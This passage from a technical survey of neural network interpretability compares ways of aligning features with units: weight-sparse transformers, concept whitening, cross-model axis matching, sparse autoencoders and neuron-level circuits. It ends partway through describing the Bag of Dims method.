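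Sparse weights make the coordinates of the residual stream special, although the usual architecture does not. A neuron needs one weight to read a feature that lies on a single coordinate, but a hundred to read one spread over a hundred coordinates. After a random rotation of a 2,048-coordinate stream, a neuron that used to read four coordinates would need nonzero weights on almost all 2,048. The limit on nonzero weights rules this out, so the stream can no longer be rotated freely. Gao and colleagues also set all but the largest quarter of the activations to zero where layers read from and write to the stream, which singles out the same coordinates.

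To see whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons, attention channels and residual coordinates that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. They call this set a circuit, and measured its size by counting the nonzero weights connecting its units. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same overall loss on code.

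That ratio compares connections, so it does not mean 16 times fewer units. In a dense model, nearly every weight between two groups of units is nonzero, so ten units that feed ten others add about 100 connections. The same number of units in a sparse model might have only ten connections. The ratio therefore partly reflects the sparsity that training imposed, though fewer connections do make a computation easier to follow.

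The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

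A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a stronger test because it predicted a mistake the model would make. The model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. In a long list, other tokens should dilute that average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result supports the explanation of the circuit, but not the claim that each unit in it has only one meaning.

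When Gao and colleagues checked units from the quotation circuit on the full range of training text, only some were exactly monosemantic. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things, though less than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can also be interpreted individually, which is not the case in the dense models it examines.

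Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues think better training methods and software would help, but they do not expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency. They also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

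Partly for this reason, they tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a sparse model could help researchers study a dense model without replacing it.

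### Concept whitening

In image networks, researchers can also choose which features go on which axes. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced a batch normalisation layer with a module that does this in two stages. The first is whitening, which subtracts the mean μ from the activation vector z and multiplies the result by a matrix W:

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

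and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. Any rotation of them has the same properties, so the second stage is free to choose one. Given example images for k concepts, it looks for perpendicular axes q₁, …, q_k that maximise

Σⱼ (average of qⱼ · ψ(z) over the images of concept j).

Training alternates between the network's ordinary task and this objective, updating the rotation every 20 batches. The concept examples can come from a separate dataset, so the main training images need no extra labels.

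Chen and colleagues added the module to four networks already trained to classify scenes, then trained each for one more pass through the data. With three concepts at a time, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. It fell from 54.5% to 53.9% in a ResNet-18 and rose from 54.7% to 54.9% in a ResNet-50.

They also report that the average cosine between images of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. This is evidence that whitening separates the concepts, but not that the concepts lie on the axes. The second stage is a rotation, and rotations do not change cosines. A better test of alignment is how well a single axis distinguishes images of its concept from images of 79 other concepts. The module's axes generally did this better than both the best single channel of an ordinary network and directions fitted to each concept after training.

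The network also used these axes to classify scenes. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the values on the "airplane" axis between images, the network became worse at recognising airfields but not bedrooms.

Assigning a concept to an axis does not guarantee that the layer can represent it. With the module in the second layer of a network, the images that scored highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects against blue backgrounds, whether or not the objects were aeroplanes. The objective also does not determine the axes that have no assigned concept, so they may be as hard to interpret as before.

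Whitening also causes a problem for concepts that tend to occur together, such as aeroplanes and sky, because it makes their axes uncorrelated. If the strengths of two concepts have a correlation of 0.8 and the axes treat them equally, each axis can have a correlation of at most 0.89 with its own concept. Chen and colleagues suggest allowing correlations within groups of related concepts, so that each group, rather than each concept, would have its own set of axes.

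### What each method gives up

| Method | Cost | What can remain mixed |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU alone | Performance of a model 30–50% smaller | Not measured in detail |
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Almost none in performance | Features in weak activations |
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100–1,000 times the compute at equal ability | Concepts in more complex tasks |
| Concept whitening | Under one point of accuracy; labelled examples | Everything without an assigned axis |

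The drawbacks of these methods are not directly comparable, because the methods differ in what they align and how they measure it. Concept whitening has the smallest effect on performance, but it aligns only a few concepts chosen in advance. The other two methods need no list of concepts. SoLU with LayerNorm adds little overhead, but it may make the remaining features harder to find than in an ordinary model. A weight-sparse model exposes more of its computation, but it takes too much compute to use for the largest models.

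None of these methods put all of a layer's features on separate neurons without a loss. Superposition would explain this, and one result from Gao and colleagues fits that explanation particularly well. When they made their models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models predicted code better and their circuits became smaller. This would happen if the narrower models had too few neurons for their features, though a wider model also allows more possible arrangements of the same number of connections.

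## Whether independently trained networks share the same axes

Researchers can also look for special axes without changing training, by comparing two separately trained networks. If a layer's axes were arbitrary, two training runs could represent the same features, with the same distances between inputs, but their individual units would agree only by chance. In the two-number layer, for example, one run might store curvature and redness on its axes while another stores the turned coordinates u and v. If curvature and redness are independent and vary equally, no unit in the first run has a correlation above 0.71 with a unit in the second. Chance agreement is much weaker in wide layers, where two random axes with 512 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.04. If the units of two networks agree better than they would after a random rotation, something must have favoured certain axes.

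Many standard ways of comparing networks cannot detect this. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that most existing measures ignore rotation by design, because researchers often care more about distances and angles than about the tuning of individual neurons. For example, representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the similarities between pairs of inputs, so it would give the two runs above a perfect score. Comparing axes requires matching individual units.

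In an early attempt to do this, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (*Convergent Learning*, 2015) found that some features appeared reliably in several networks and others did not. Groups of units covered the same low-dimensional subspaces in different networks, but the specific axes within those subspaces differed, as they do for the two runs in the curvature example. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks mix codes that use single units with codes spread over several. This counts against fully arbitrary axes, because a random rotation of a whole layer would spread each feature over nearly all of its units, and small groups of units in one network would then not correspond to small groups in another.

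The best-known recurring units are learned filters in the first layers of vision networks. Yamins and Nayebi point out that networks trained to classify photographs develop filters that respond to striped patches in one orientation, much like many neurons in the first visual area of the brain.

### Matching units before and after a rotation

In the conference abstract *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues tested for shared axes in brains and in convolutional networks. A full article followed in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Their matching procedure compares a source X with a target Y, either of which can be a network layer or a set of brain recordings.

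1. Present the same stimuli to both systems and set some of the stimuli aside.
2. For each target unit j, find the source unit p(j) whose responses correlate most strongly with it on the remaining stimuli.
3. Measure the correlation of each pair on the stimuli that were set aside, and average over the target units:

   score = (1/d) Σⱼ ρ(X_p(j), Yⱼ),

   where d is the number of target units and ρ is the correlation.
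4. Rotate the source's axes at random and repeat the matching from the beginning.

If the rotated source scores lower, only the choice of axes can be the cause, as in the rotation test of *Network Dissection*. Testing on new stimuli matters because the best of several hundred candidates will always look good on the stimuli used to pick it.

Khosla and colleagues found consistent axes across individual brains and across networks with different architectures and learning objectives. Brains and networks also shared axes when both processed the same sense, such as vision or hearing. Srivastava and colleagues note that some axes in high-level perceptual areas respond selectively to faces, places and food, which might reflect their biological importance. But convolutional networks have no evolutionary history, so biological importance can't be the only cause of consistent axes.

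Brown and colleagues found that the neurons of two trained ResNets matched far from perfectly, and usually less well than those of two untrained ones. This is compatible with the result of the rotation test, which compares a trained network with a rotated copy of itself, not with an untrained one. Two networks can match poorly overall and still match better on their native axes than on random ones.

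According to the 2025 abstract, the shared axes also let a system use fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and they improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. If so, separate systems with no common origin might arrive at these axes because they work better.

### Twelve language models

The residual stream is a harder case because a transformer could work equally well on any rotated version of it. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the matching procedure on the residual coordinates of 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The models came from six families, including GPT-2, Llama, Pythia and one non-transformer family, Mamba.

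The team ran each model on 627 sentences and averaged its residual vectors over the tokens of each sentence. They left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because in most of the models these tokens had vectors orders of magnitude longer than the others, which had inflated the results. The matching allowed negative correlations, so two coordinates also counted as a match if one was high whenever the other was low.

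The first test compared Pythia-160M with each of the other models. The average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference of 0.021 is small, but its 95% confidence interval (0.016 to 0.027) excludes zero, and the native axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs. Partial rotations lowered the correlation less.

One of the 12 partners, a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed, matched better than any other, with a native score of 0.30. Rotation lowered its score by about as much as it lowered the others. Sharing an architecture therefore made the two models more alike in general without noticeably increasing the advantage of the native axes.

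Scores on random axes probably reach about 0.25 because many coordinates respond to the same broad properties of a sentence, such as its length or topic. These shared properties also make the test harder to interpret, because rotating the source can lower the correlations they produce. Suppose one shared property accounts for a quarter of the variance of every unit in the target model. A source coordinate that carries only that property then has a correlation of 0.5 with every target unit. A random rotation of the source spreads the property over all its coordinates. If the property then accounts for a quarter of each coordinate's variance, it contributes only 0.25 to the correlation.

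The rotation lowers the score in this example even if the target's own axes are arbitrary. Several target units can be matched to the same source unit, so a single unusual source coordinate can raise the whole average. The result is good evidence that the source coordinates are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that particular units recur from model to model. Rotating the target as well would help distinguish these two possibilities. If the source's native axes still scored higher than its rotated axes when the target was rotated, the advantage could not come from matching axes in the two models. Requiring each target unit to be matched to a different source unit would also help.

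### Brain responses and linguistic properties

de Varda and colleagues then replaced the second model with brain scans of nine people reading the same sentences, collected for an earlier study in two experiments. The units to match were voxels, small blocks of tissue, in the brain's language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions that the researchers located separately in each person. The native axes again did better for all 12 models in both experiments. Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other.

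These correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. The team analyzed only the most reliable fifth of the voxels, and even these correlated with themselves across sessions at an average of only 0.089 and 0.131 in the two experiments. A voxel also contains very many neurons, so a match between a coordinate and a voxel is not a match between two single units. The advantage in the second experiment also became marginal when the matching allowed only positive correlations, as in the original procedure. de Varda and colleagues attribute this to the largest GPT-2 model, where all coordinates in the late layers share one direction with the same sign.

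Neither comparison shows what the coordinates represent. For that, the team used five sets of linguistic properties.

- Word forms: correct and incorrect endings on invented words.
- Grammar: 12 kinds of sentence pairs from BLiMP, in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not.
- Categories: phrases such as "caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems".
- Perception: ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through each of six senses.
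- Emotion: ratings of how pleasant, exciting and controllable a word's meaning is.

Each property's score is its correlation with the single best coordinate, again on held-out examples. The last column of the table gives the scores after a single rotation optimised for all the properties together.

| Property | Native score minus random score | Models in which native did better | Score on optimised axes |
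|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Perception | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The native axes were better on average for all 12 kinds of grammatical pair, though the difference was statistically significant for only eight. The effects seemed larger for irregular word forms and agreement than for purely structural rules, such as what a pronoun can refer to.

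Unlike the outlier studies, this provides direct evidence about ordinary residual coordinates. It suggests that a native coordinate tends to carry slightly more information about these properties than a random direction does, but can still respond to many other things.

### How far the native axes are from the best ones

In the same study, the team searched for the rotation that maximises the matching score. Most small changes to a rotation matrix produce a matrix that is no longer a rotation, so the team wrote the rotation as exp(S), where Sᵀ = −S. Every such S gives a rotation, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust it freely. The search started from the native axes, and the team again scored the result on examples not used for fitting.

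In every model and for every target, the optimised axes beat the native ones, usually by a wide margin. The authors therefore call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random axes but well short of the best available.

For a single linguistic property, the optimised rotation only has to align one axis with the direction that best predicts the property. The gap therefore shows that the model represents the property mostly along a direction that is not a native axis, but not that a whole basis of meaningful axes exists.

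Fitting one shared rotation to all the properties gave almost the same scores as fitting a separate rotation to each; the largest difference was 0.015. So the optimised scores were not high only because each property could use its own rotation. But the tasks involve only 23 labels and rating scales, and every model has hundreds of coordinates, so it is not very hard to fit all the properties into one set of perpendicular axes if their directions do not overlap much.

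The native axes come closer to the optimum for brain responses. When the team included all the language-network voxels, the random, native and optimised scores were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. Both times, the native axes were about a third of the way from random to optimised. Noise in the recordings probably also limits how good a rotation the search can find, so the true optimum may be further away.

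de Varda and colleagues also asked what the native axes might be useful for. They fitted a regression that predicts each linguistic property from all the coordinates at once, after scaling every coordinate to the same variance, and measured the kurtosis of the regression weights, which is high when a few coordinates have most of the weight. It was higher on the native axes than on rotated ones in every model. The team suggests that reading each property from a few coordinates could reduce interference between properties, but did not test this. The regression is also the researchers' own, so it does not show that the model's later layers read these properties from the same few coordinates.

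### Growth during training

If the architecture caused the native advantage, the advantage should exist before training. De Varda and colleagues checked this with Pythia, whose developers released copies of each model from many points in its training. For each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, they compared two models with different random seeds at 29 points in training.

Before training, the native axes scored only 0.003 higher than rotated ones on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the end of training, this advantage had grown in all five model sizes, to between 0.009 and 0.017. Most of the growth came after about 60 billion tokens. Training must therefore produce most of the effect.

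The advantage did not always track the overall similarity of the models. In the two largest sizes, similarity measured by RSA rose throughout training, but the matching score peaked early, between about 500 and 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered. The individual coordinates of two models can therefore become less alike even as the distances between their sentence representations become more similar.

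The theorem by Yamins and Nayebi does not cover residual coordinates, so it cannot explain why they agree across models. de Varda and colleagues suggest that the coordinates could get their tuning from the hidden neurons of the MLP layers, where the theorem could apply. If a few neurons supply most of what the MLP layers write to a coordinate, the coordinate will respond to much the same inputs as those neurons. If the same neurons recur in other models, the coordinate's tuning will too. Adam scales each weight's update separately, which could encourage such concentrated connections.

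This explanation depends on MLP neurons recurring across models. Gurnee and others looked for such "universal neurons" in GPT-2 models in 2024. The explanation also predicts that the residual coordinates with the clearest counterparts in other models get most of their input from a few recurring neurons, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

### A nearly random rotation between training runs

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different random seeds and claims that their residual streams differ by an essentially random rotation.

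Let A₁ and A₂ be matrices holding the residual vectors of two models for the same text, with one row per token. McCann looked for the orthogonal matrix R that makes A₂R as close as possible to A₁. Orthogonal Procrustes, a standard method, computes R directly from just one batch of text.

To test whether R captures a real correspondence, McCann used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed the other models' vectors badly, and in most layers it did worse than always guessing the average activation vector. When McCann first multiplied the second model's vectors by R, the same SAE recovered 85% to 99% of their variance, so the residual streams have much in common but on different axes.

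Individual features matched less closely than these percentages suggest. McCann measured how similarly an SAE feature responded to the same text in two models. Depending on the layer, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. A rotation therefore explains a large part of the difference between two runs, but not all of it.

### What the random-rotation tests can detect

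McCann offers three tests of whether R is random. The first measures its distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves every axis where it is. For any rotation in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 Σᵢ Rᵢᵢ,

where the left side is the sum of the squared differences between all the entries. The diagonal entries of a random rotation average zero, so with 512 coordinates the distance should be √1024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99.

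This test would give almost the same result if the two models had identical units in a different order. R would then have a single 1 in every row and column. A random reordering leaves only about one coordinate in its original place, so the expected distance is about √1022, or 31.97. The second test, which compares the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations, has a similar weakness, because the eigenvalues of a random reordering are also spread almost evenly around the unit circle.

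Coordinate order is not an issue when both vectors come from the same training run. McCann compared a model early in training, at step 3,000, with the same model at the end and found a distance of 16.8. By the formula, the average cosine between a coordinate and its earlier version was about 0.72. A run therefore keeps its axes to a considerable degree, even though another run would have ended up with different ones.

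The third test is the most informative about shared units. It finds the reordering P closest to R. If the two models had identical units in a different order, the distance between P and R would be zero, but McCann measured 29.6. The same formula, with P in place of I, gives an average cosine of 0.14 between matched coordinates. Choosing the best partners for 512 random axes would give roughly 0.13 by chance, so the two models do not share most of their axes.

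But this test would also miss a small amount of agreement. If ten of the 512 coordinates matched perfectly and the rest were random, the distance would fall by only about 0.3, from roughly 29.8 to 29.5. The measured value lies between these, but that is weak evidence of agreement. If the search for the best reordering also allowed coordinates to change sign, chance alone could account for most of the drop from 29.8.

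R also gives every direction in the residual stream equal weight. It maps even those directions in which the activations vary little and the two models may have nothing in common. Those directions will make R look more random than the correspondence between the models' main features is.

The two studies are therefore compatible. They overlap, since the training comparison by de Varda and colleagues includes pairs of Pythia models with 70 million parameters. None of the five sizes they compared showed a final native advantage above 0.017, and such a small effect could easily exist in models whose axes look random on all three of McCann's tests. R as a whole can fairly be called "essentially random", even though a more sensitive test can detect that it is "not arbitrary". The overall randomness matters more in practice, because someone who finds a meaningful direction in one model can't expect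 it to work in another without first rotating it.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each model and compared the SAEs' learned directions without applying R. In the intermediate layers, the best matches had an average cosine above 0.9. If a random rotation separated the two models, the best match among the SAE's 4,096 directions should have a cosine of only about 0.16.

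McCann concludes that the directions an SAE uses to write its reconstruction agree across models, while those it uses to read the activations do not. But to reconstruct activations well, an SAE has to write along directions in which they vary, and a random rotation would move those too. The agreement may arise because the SAEs started from the same random directions and moved little during training. In that case, the high cosines would not show whether the two models share features.

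### Why the native axes of convolutional networks do better

de Varda and colleagues report that the native axes of convolutional networks, and of the sensory areas of the brain, are much closer to the best achievable alignment than the residual coordinates of language models are. They suggest that language may require more sharing. The same vector has to carry word forms, grammar, meaning and the topic of a conversation, and giving each variable an axis of its own could use up too much of a limited space. In support, they cite evidence that the brain's language network handles word meaning and grammar in the same regions.

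The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because it compares convolutional channels in vision networks with residual coordinates in language networks. Channels normally pass through a ReLU and residual coordinates don't, so we should expect stronger axes in the channels even if the switch from vision to language had no effect. Godfrey and colleagues found that removing the ReLU after each residual addition in a ResNet-50 was enough to eliminate the native channels' advantage over rotated ones.

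Running the same matching test on the hidden MLP neurons of language models could separate the two explanations. If those neurons came about as close to their optimum as convolutional channels do, the architecture would explain most of the contrast. If they also fell far short, language would be a more plausible cause. One could also test a vision network whose residual stream has no elementwise functions, which would change the architecture but keep the task the same.

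## Learned directions compared with native neurons

De Varda and colleagues found rotations that outperformed the native axes in every language model they tested. But no rotation can undo superposition, because a layer with d coordinates still has only d axes after any rotation. In the five-feature network of Elhage and colleagues, the feature directions lie 72 degrees apart in a plane. If one axis lies exactly along a feature, the other four features are 18 or 36 degrees from the nearest axis. Even without the requirement that they be perpendicular, two axes can match only two of the five features. In general, d axes can match at most 2d features, even if opposite features share axes, as some do in the toy models.

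Giving every feature its own direction may therefore require more directions than coordinates. A basis of a d-dimensional space has exactly d directions, and every activation vector has one set of coefficients on them. An overcomplete dictionary has more than d directions, so a vector has infinitely many sets of coefficients. Suppose we add a third direction, halfway between the axes, to the two-number layer that stores curvature and redness. The vector (2, 2) can then be described as 2 of curvature plus 2 of redness, as 2.83 of the new direction, or as a mixture of all three. The usual rule is to choose the description that uses the fewest directions, which makes sense if most features are absent from most inputs.

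### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary and computes the coefficients. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version. For an activation vector x, it computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ.

The rows fᵢ of M are the dictionary's directions, cᵢ is the strength of direction i, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

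‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ |cᵢ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most of the cᵢ to zero, and α sets the balance between the two. Every row of M has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

An SAE whose five rows are the pentagon's directions can undo the superposition in that network as long as the features occur one at a time. If one feature is present at strength 1, its own row gives 1, its two neighbours give 0.31 and the other two give −0.81. Setting every entry of b to −0.31 leaves only the correct feature after the ReLU, but at strength 0.69. Bricken and colleagues give the encoder its own weights instead of reusing M, so it can correct the strength.

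Some combinations remain ambiguous. If two features 144 degrees apart are both present at strength 1, their sum is the same vector that the feature between them would produce at strength 0.62. The SAE will find that one feature instead, and the mistake can't be detected from the vector alone. Such coincidences are rare when features are sparse.

Bricken and colleagues tried several dictionary learning methods more powerful than a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but worried that these might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE does one matrix multiplication and one ReLU, much like the MLP layers that have to read the features, so it should be about as good as those layers at separating them. It also scales easily to billions of activation vectors.

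### Language models: residual coordinates and MLP neurons

Cunningham and colleagues compared their dictionary with four alternatives in the residual stream: the native coordinates, random directions, principal components, and the axes from independent component analysis (ICA), which makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. In their automated scoring method, a language model reads passages on which a direction is active, writes a description of the direction, and uses that description to predict the direction's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

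Among 150 directions from each method, the SAE's scored far higher on average in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE was barely better than the alternatives in the final layer. ICA finds no more directions than there are coordinates, so its layer 4 result suggests that a well-chosen ordinary basis can sometimes match a dictionary on this score. The score may also be less reliable in later layers, where a direction's effect on the output often explains it better than the text that activates it.

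Individual scores also vary widely around the average. The first five directions in the layer 1 dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. One of the higher-scoring ones responds to the letter W and words that begin with it.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should answer "Bob". They edited the residual stream, one direction at a time, to make the model behave as if "Bob" were "Vanessa". The SAE's directions needed fewer edits than principal components to reach the same level of success. A dictionary trained without the sparsity term (α = 0) lost this advantage, so the term helped to find directions that the model uses. However, dictionaries with a larger α reconstructed the activations less accurately and left more of the behaviour unchanged.

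These results provide little evidence about neurons, because the native axes in the comparison are residual coordinates. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a layer that has a privileged basis, the 512 ReLU neurons of a one-layer transformer. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 in detail. One of the layer's neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the typical learned direction is interpretable and more monosemantic than the neurons, and that several of the directions they examined closely do not correspond to any neuron. This is better evidence that features and neurons do not line up than any result from the residual stream, though features are under unusually strong pressure to share neurons in such a narrow layer.

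The researchers had also tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, in the extreme case by letting only one neuron be active at a time. The neurons still mixed features. To see why, suppose that four features occur equally often, one at a time, and each determines the next token. If a single on-off neuron detects only the first feature, the network predicts perfectly when the neuron is on and must guess among three tokens when it is off. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The usual training objective for language models therefore favours the mixed neuron even without superposition. An SAE minimises squared error instead, which need not favour mixing.

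### Image networks

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* compares learned directions with the 256 channels in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. It measures a direction's interpretability by the average visual similarity of the five images that activate it most. Directions from K-means scored highest, ahead of the channels, principal components, ICA and an SAE. K-means groups images with similar activation vectors and uses the centre of each group as a direction.

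K-means scored equally well with 128, 256 and 512 groups, so directions can score better than channels without outnumbering them. This is evidence that features do not line up with channels, but not that they are in superposition. K-means also has an advantage on this measure because it groups images that the network already represents similarly. The measure uses only the top five images, so it can give a high score to a direction that mixes features, as happened with the red curves on the rotated axis. The measure matched human judgements reasonably well only in early layers.

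InceptionV1's channels include the best-studied curve detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs find additional curve detectors, which fill gaps in the orientations the channels cover. If so, some features in a family can lie off the native axes even when others clearly line up with them.

Vision transformers, like language models, have a residual stream. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, describes vision transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks, but takes this claim from earlier work and does not measure it. The paper compares SAE features with what it calls raw neurons, which appear to be residual coordinates, in three models trained in different ways.

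The researchers rated 640 randomly chosen units per layer without knowing which kind each was, and 16 people from outside the field did a similar test. Both groups found the SAE features more interpretable in every layer. Ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where some features seemed to represent abstract properties such as the gap between two objects. In the second layer of one model, Kim and colleagues found SAE features that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover all angles. Vision transformers can therefore learn much the same curve features as InceptionV1, which has many of them on single channels.

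### A basis chosen by its effect on the next layer

The successes of ICA and K-means leave open the possibility that features lie along an ordinary basis other than the native one. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) set out to test this in *The Local Interaction Basis*. Their method uses both the distribution of activations, which is all an SAE uses, and what the next layer does with those activations.

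1. Find the principal components of each layer's activations, drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, compute how strongly each feature of the next layer changes with each direction in this one, for every input.
3. Rotate to the perpendicular directions that account for most of this influence (the singular vectors of all the gradients taken together), drop those with none, and scale the others by their influence.

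Suppose a layer holds two uncorrelated numbers, p with a standard deviation of 10 and q with a standard deviation of 1, and the next layer computes only 5q. Principal component analysis ranks p first because it varies more. The new basis keeps q, which has an influence of 5, and drops p, which has none. The last step should also reduce the number of connections between features in neighbouring layers, though Bushnaq and colleagues have not proved that it minimises that number.

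In a transformer trained on modular addition and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the method found features that mattered more to the computation than principal components did and had fewer connections between them. But in two language models, GPT-2 small and the smaller Tinystories-1M, the connections remained dense and the features were no easier to interpret.

One would expect that failure if language models represent more features than they have dimensions, but it is weak evidence for this, because the problem could also be this particular way of choosing a basis. The study also doesn't show whether the new basis would beat native neurons, since the baseline was principal components.

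### Why neurons had looked worse in circuits

Arora and colleagues make the strongest case for returning to neurons, in a study of verb agreement that also included SAEs. They argue that two earlier choices led to the belief that neurons need larger circuits than SAE features do.

Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, not with the neurons inside the layer. When Arora and colleagues switched to the neurons, the circuits became a hundred times smaller, which removed much of the gap in size between them and SAE circuits.

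Most earlier studies had also ranked units with integrated gradients. This method gradually changes a unit's value from its level on a contrasting sentence ("The parent") to its level on the original ("The parents"), averages the gradient of the output along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the unit's value. Its estimates can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by the factor it applied on the given input, so it needs only one backward pass.

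Gated MLPs need an extra correction. If the nonlinearity is treated as a fixed factor s, a gated neuron computes h = s·g·u, where g and u are the two values it multiplies. Multiplying each value by its gradient and adding the results gives g·su + u·sg = 2h, which counts the neuron's effect twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product.

Arora and colleagues score a circuit by how much of m, the model's preference for the correct verb, it preserves:

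faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m(circuit) is the preference with all other units fixed at their averages, and m(nothing) the preference with every unit fixed. A perfect circuit scores 1, and fixing the circuit's own units instead should bring the score to 0. Using RelP, Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that were as small and faithful as those made of SAE features. A circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb. Neurons also remained competitive with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models.

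If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs. Unlike neurons, an SAE always leaves some error when it reconstructs an activation vector, and Arora and colleagues let all of that error count as one unit of a circuit.

The result is less surprising given how many neurons there are. Each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. The neurons' write directions therefore already form an overcomplete dictionary for the layer's output, with 3.5 directions per dimension, and the model itself computes the coefficients. The SAEs in the comparison had 8 directions per dimension. So the neurons' success on this task doesn't show that 4,096 axes are enough for the residual stream.

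A small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons. In a 500-unit circuit for verb agreement, one neuron is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues label each neuron's positive and negative values separately. This is sensible for gated neurons, but it means that one axis can need two descriptions.

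They also examined questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling each group's values changed the model's top answer in five of six cases, in ways that fitted the descriptions. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other state capitals. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling one neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state. The 23 neurons were a hand-picked minority, but the interventions show that some single neurons have a clear causal role.

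Kim and colleagues found that the choice of ranking method also matters in vision transformers. In the model trained on labels, correcting noisy gradients raised the faithfulness of raw-unit circuits from 26% to 61%, averaged over circuit sizes, and that of SAE circuits from 74% to 94%. In CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, the same correction left raw-unit circuits at 32%. Better ranking therefore did not close the gap between raw units and SAE features in these models. If the raw units are residual coordinates, this agrees with the language-model results, where MLP neurons are the native units that have the advantage.

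### Reading the signs of residual coordinates

In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla of Amazon Web Services makes a much stronger claim for the native axes, arguing that the residual coordinates of transformers already suffice for reading features. On this view, the sign of each coordinate represents the content and its size indicates the model's confidence. The method has four steps.

1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and record the signs of the residual coordinates at one layer.
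2. Choose 50 example tokens for a category, such as animals.
3. Keep the coordinates whose signs best separate the examples from the rest of the vocabulary, and note the expected sign of each.
4. Score any token by the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign.

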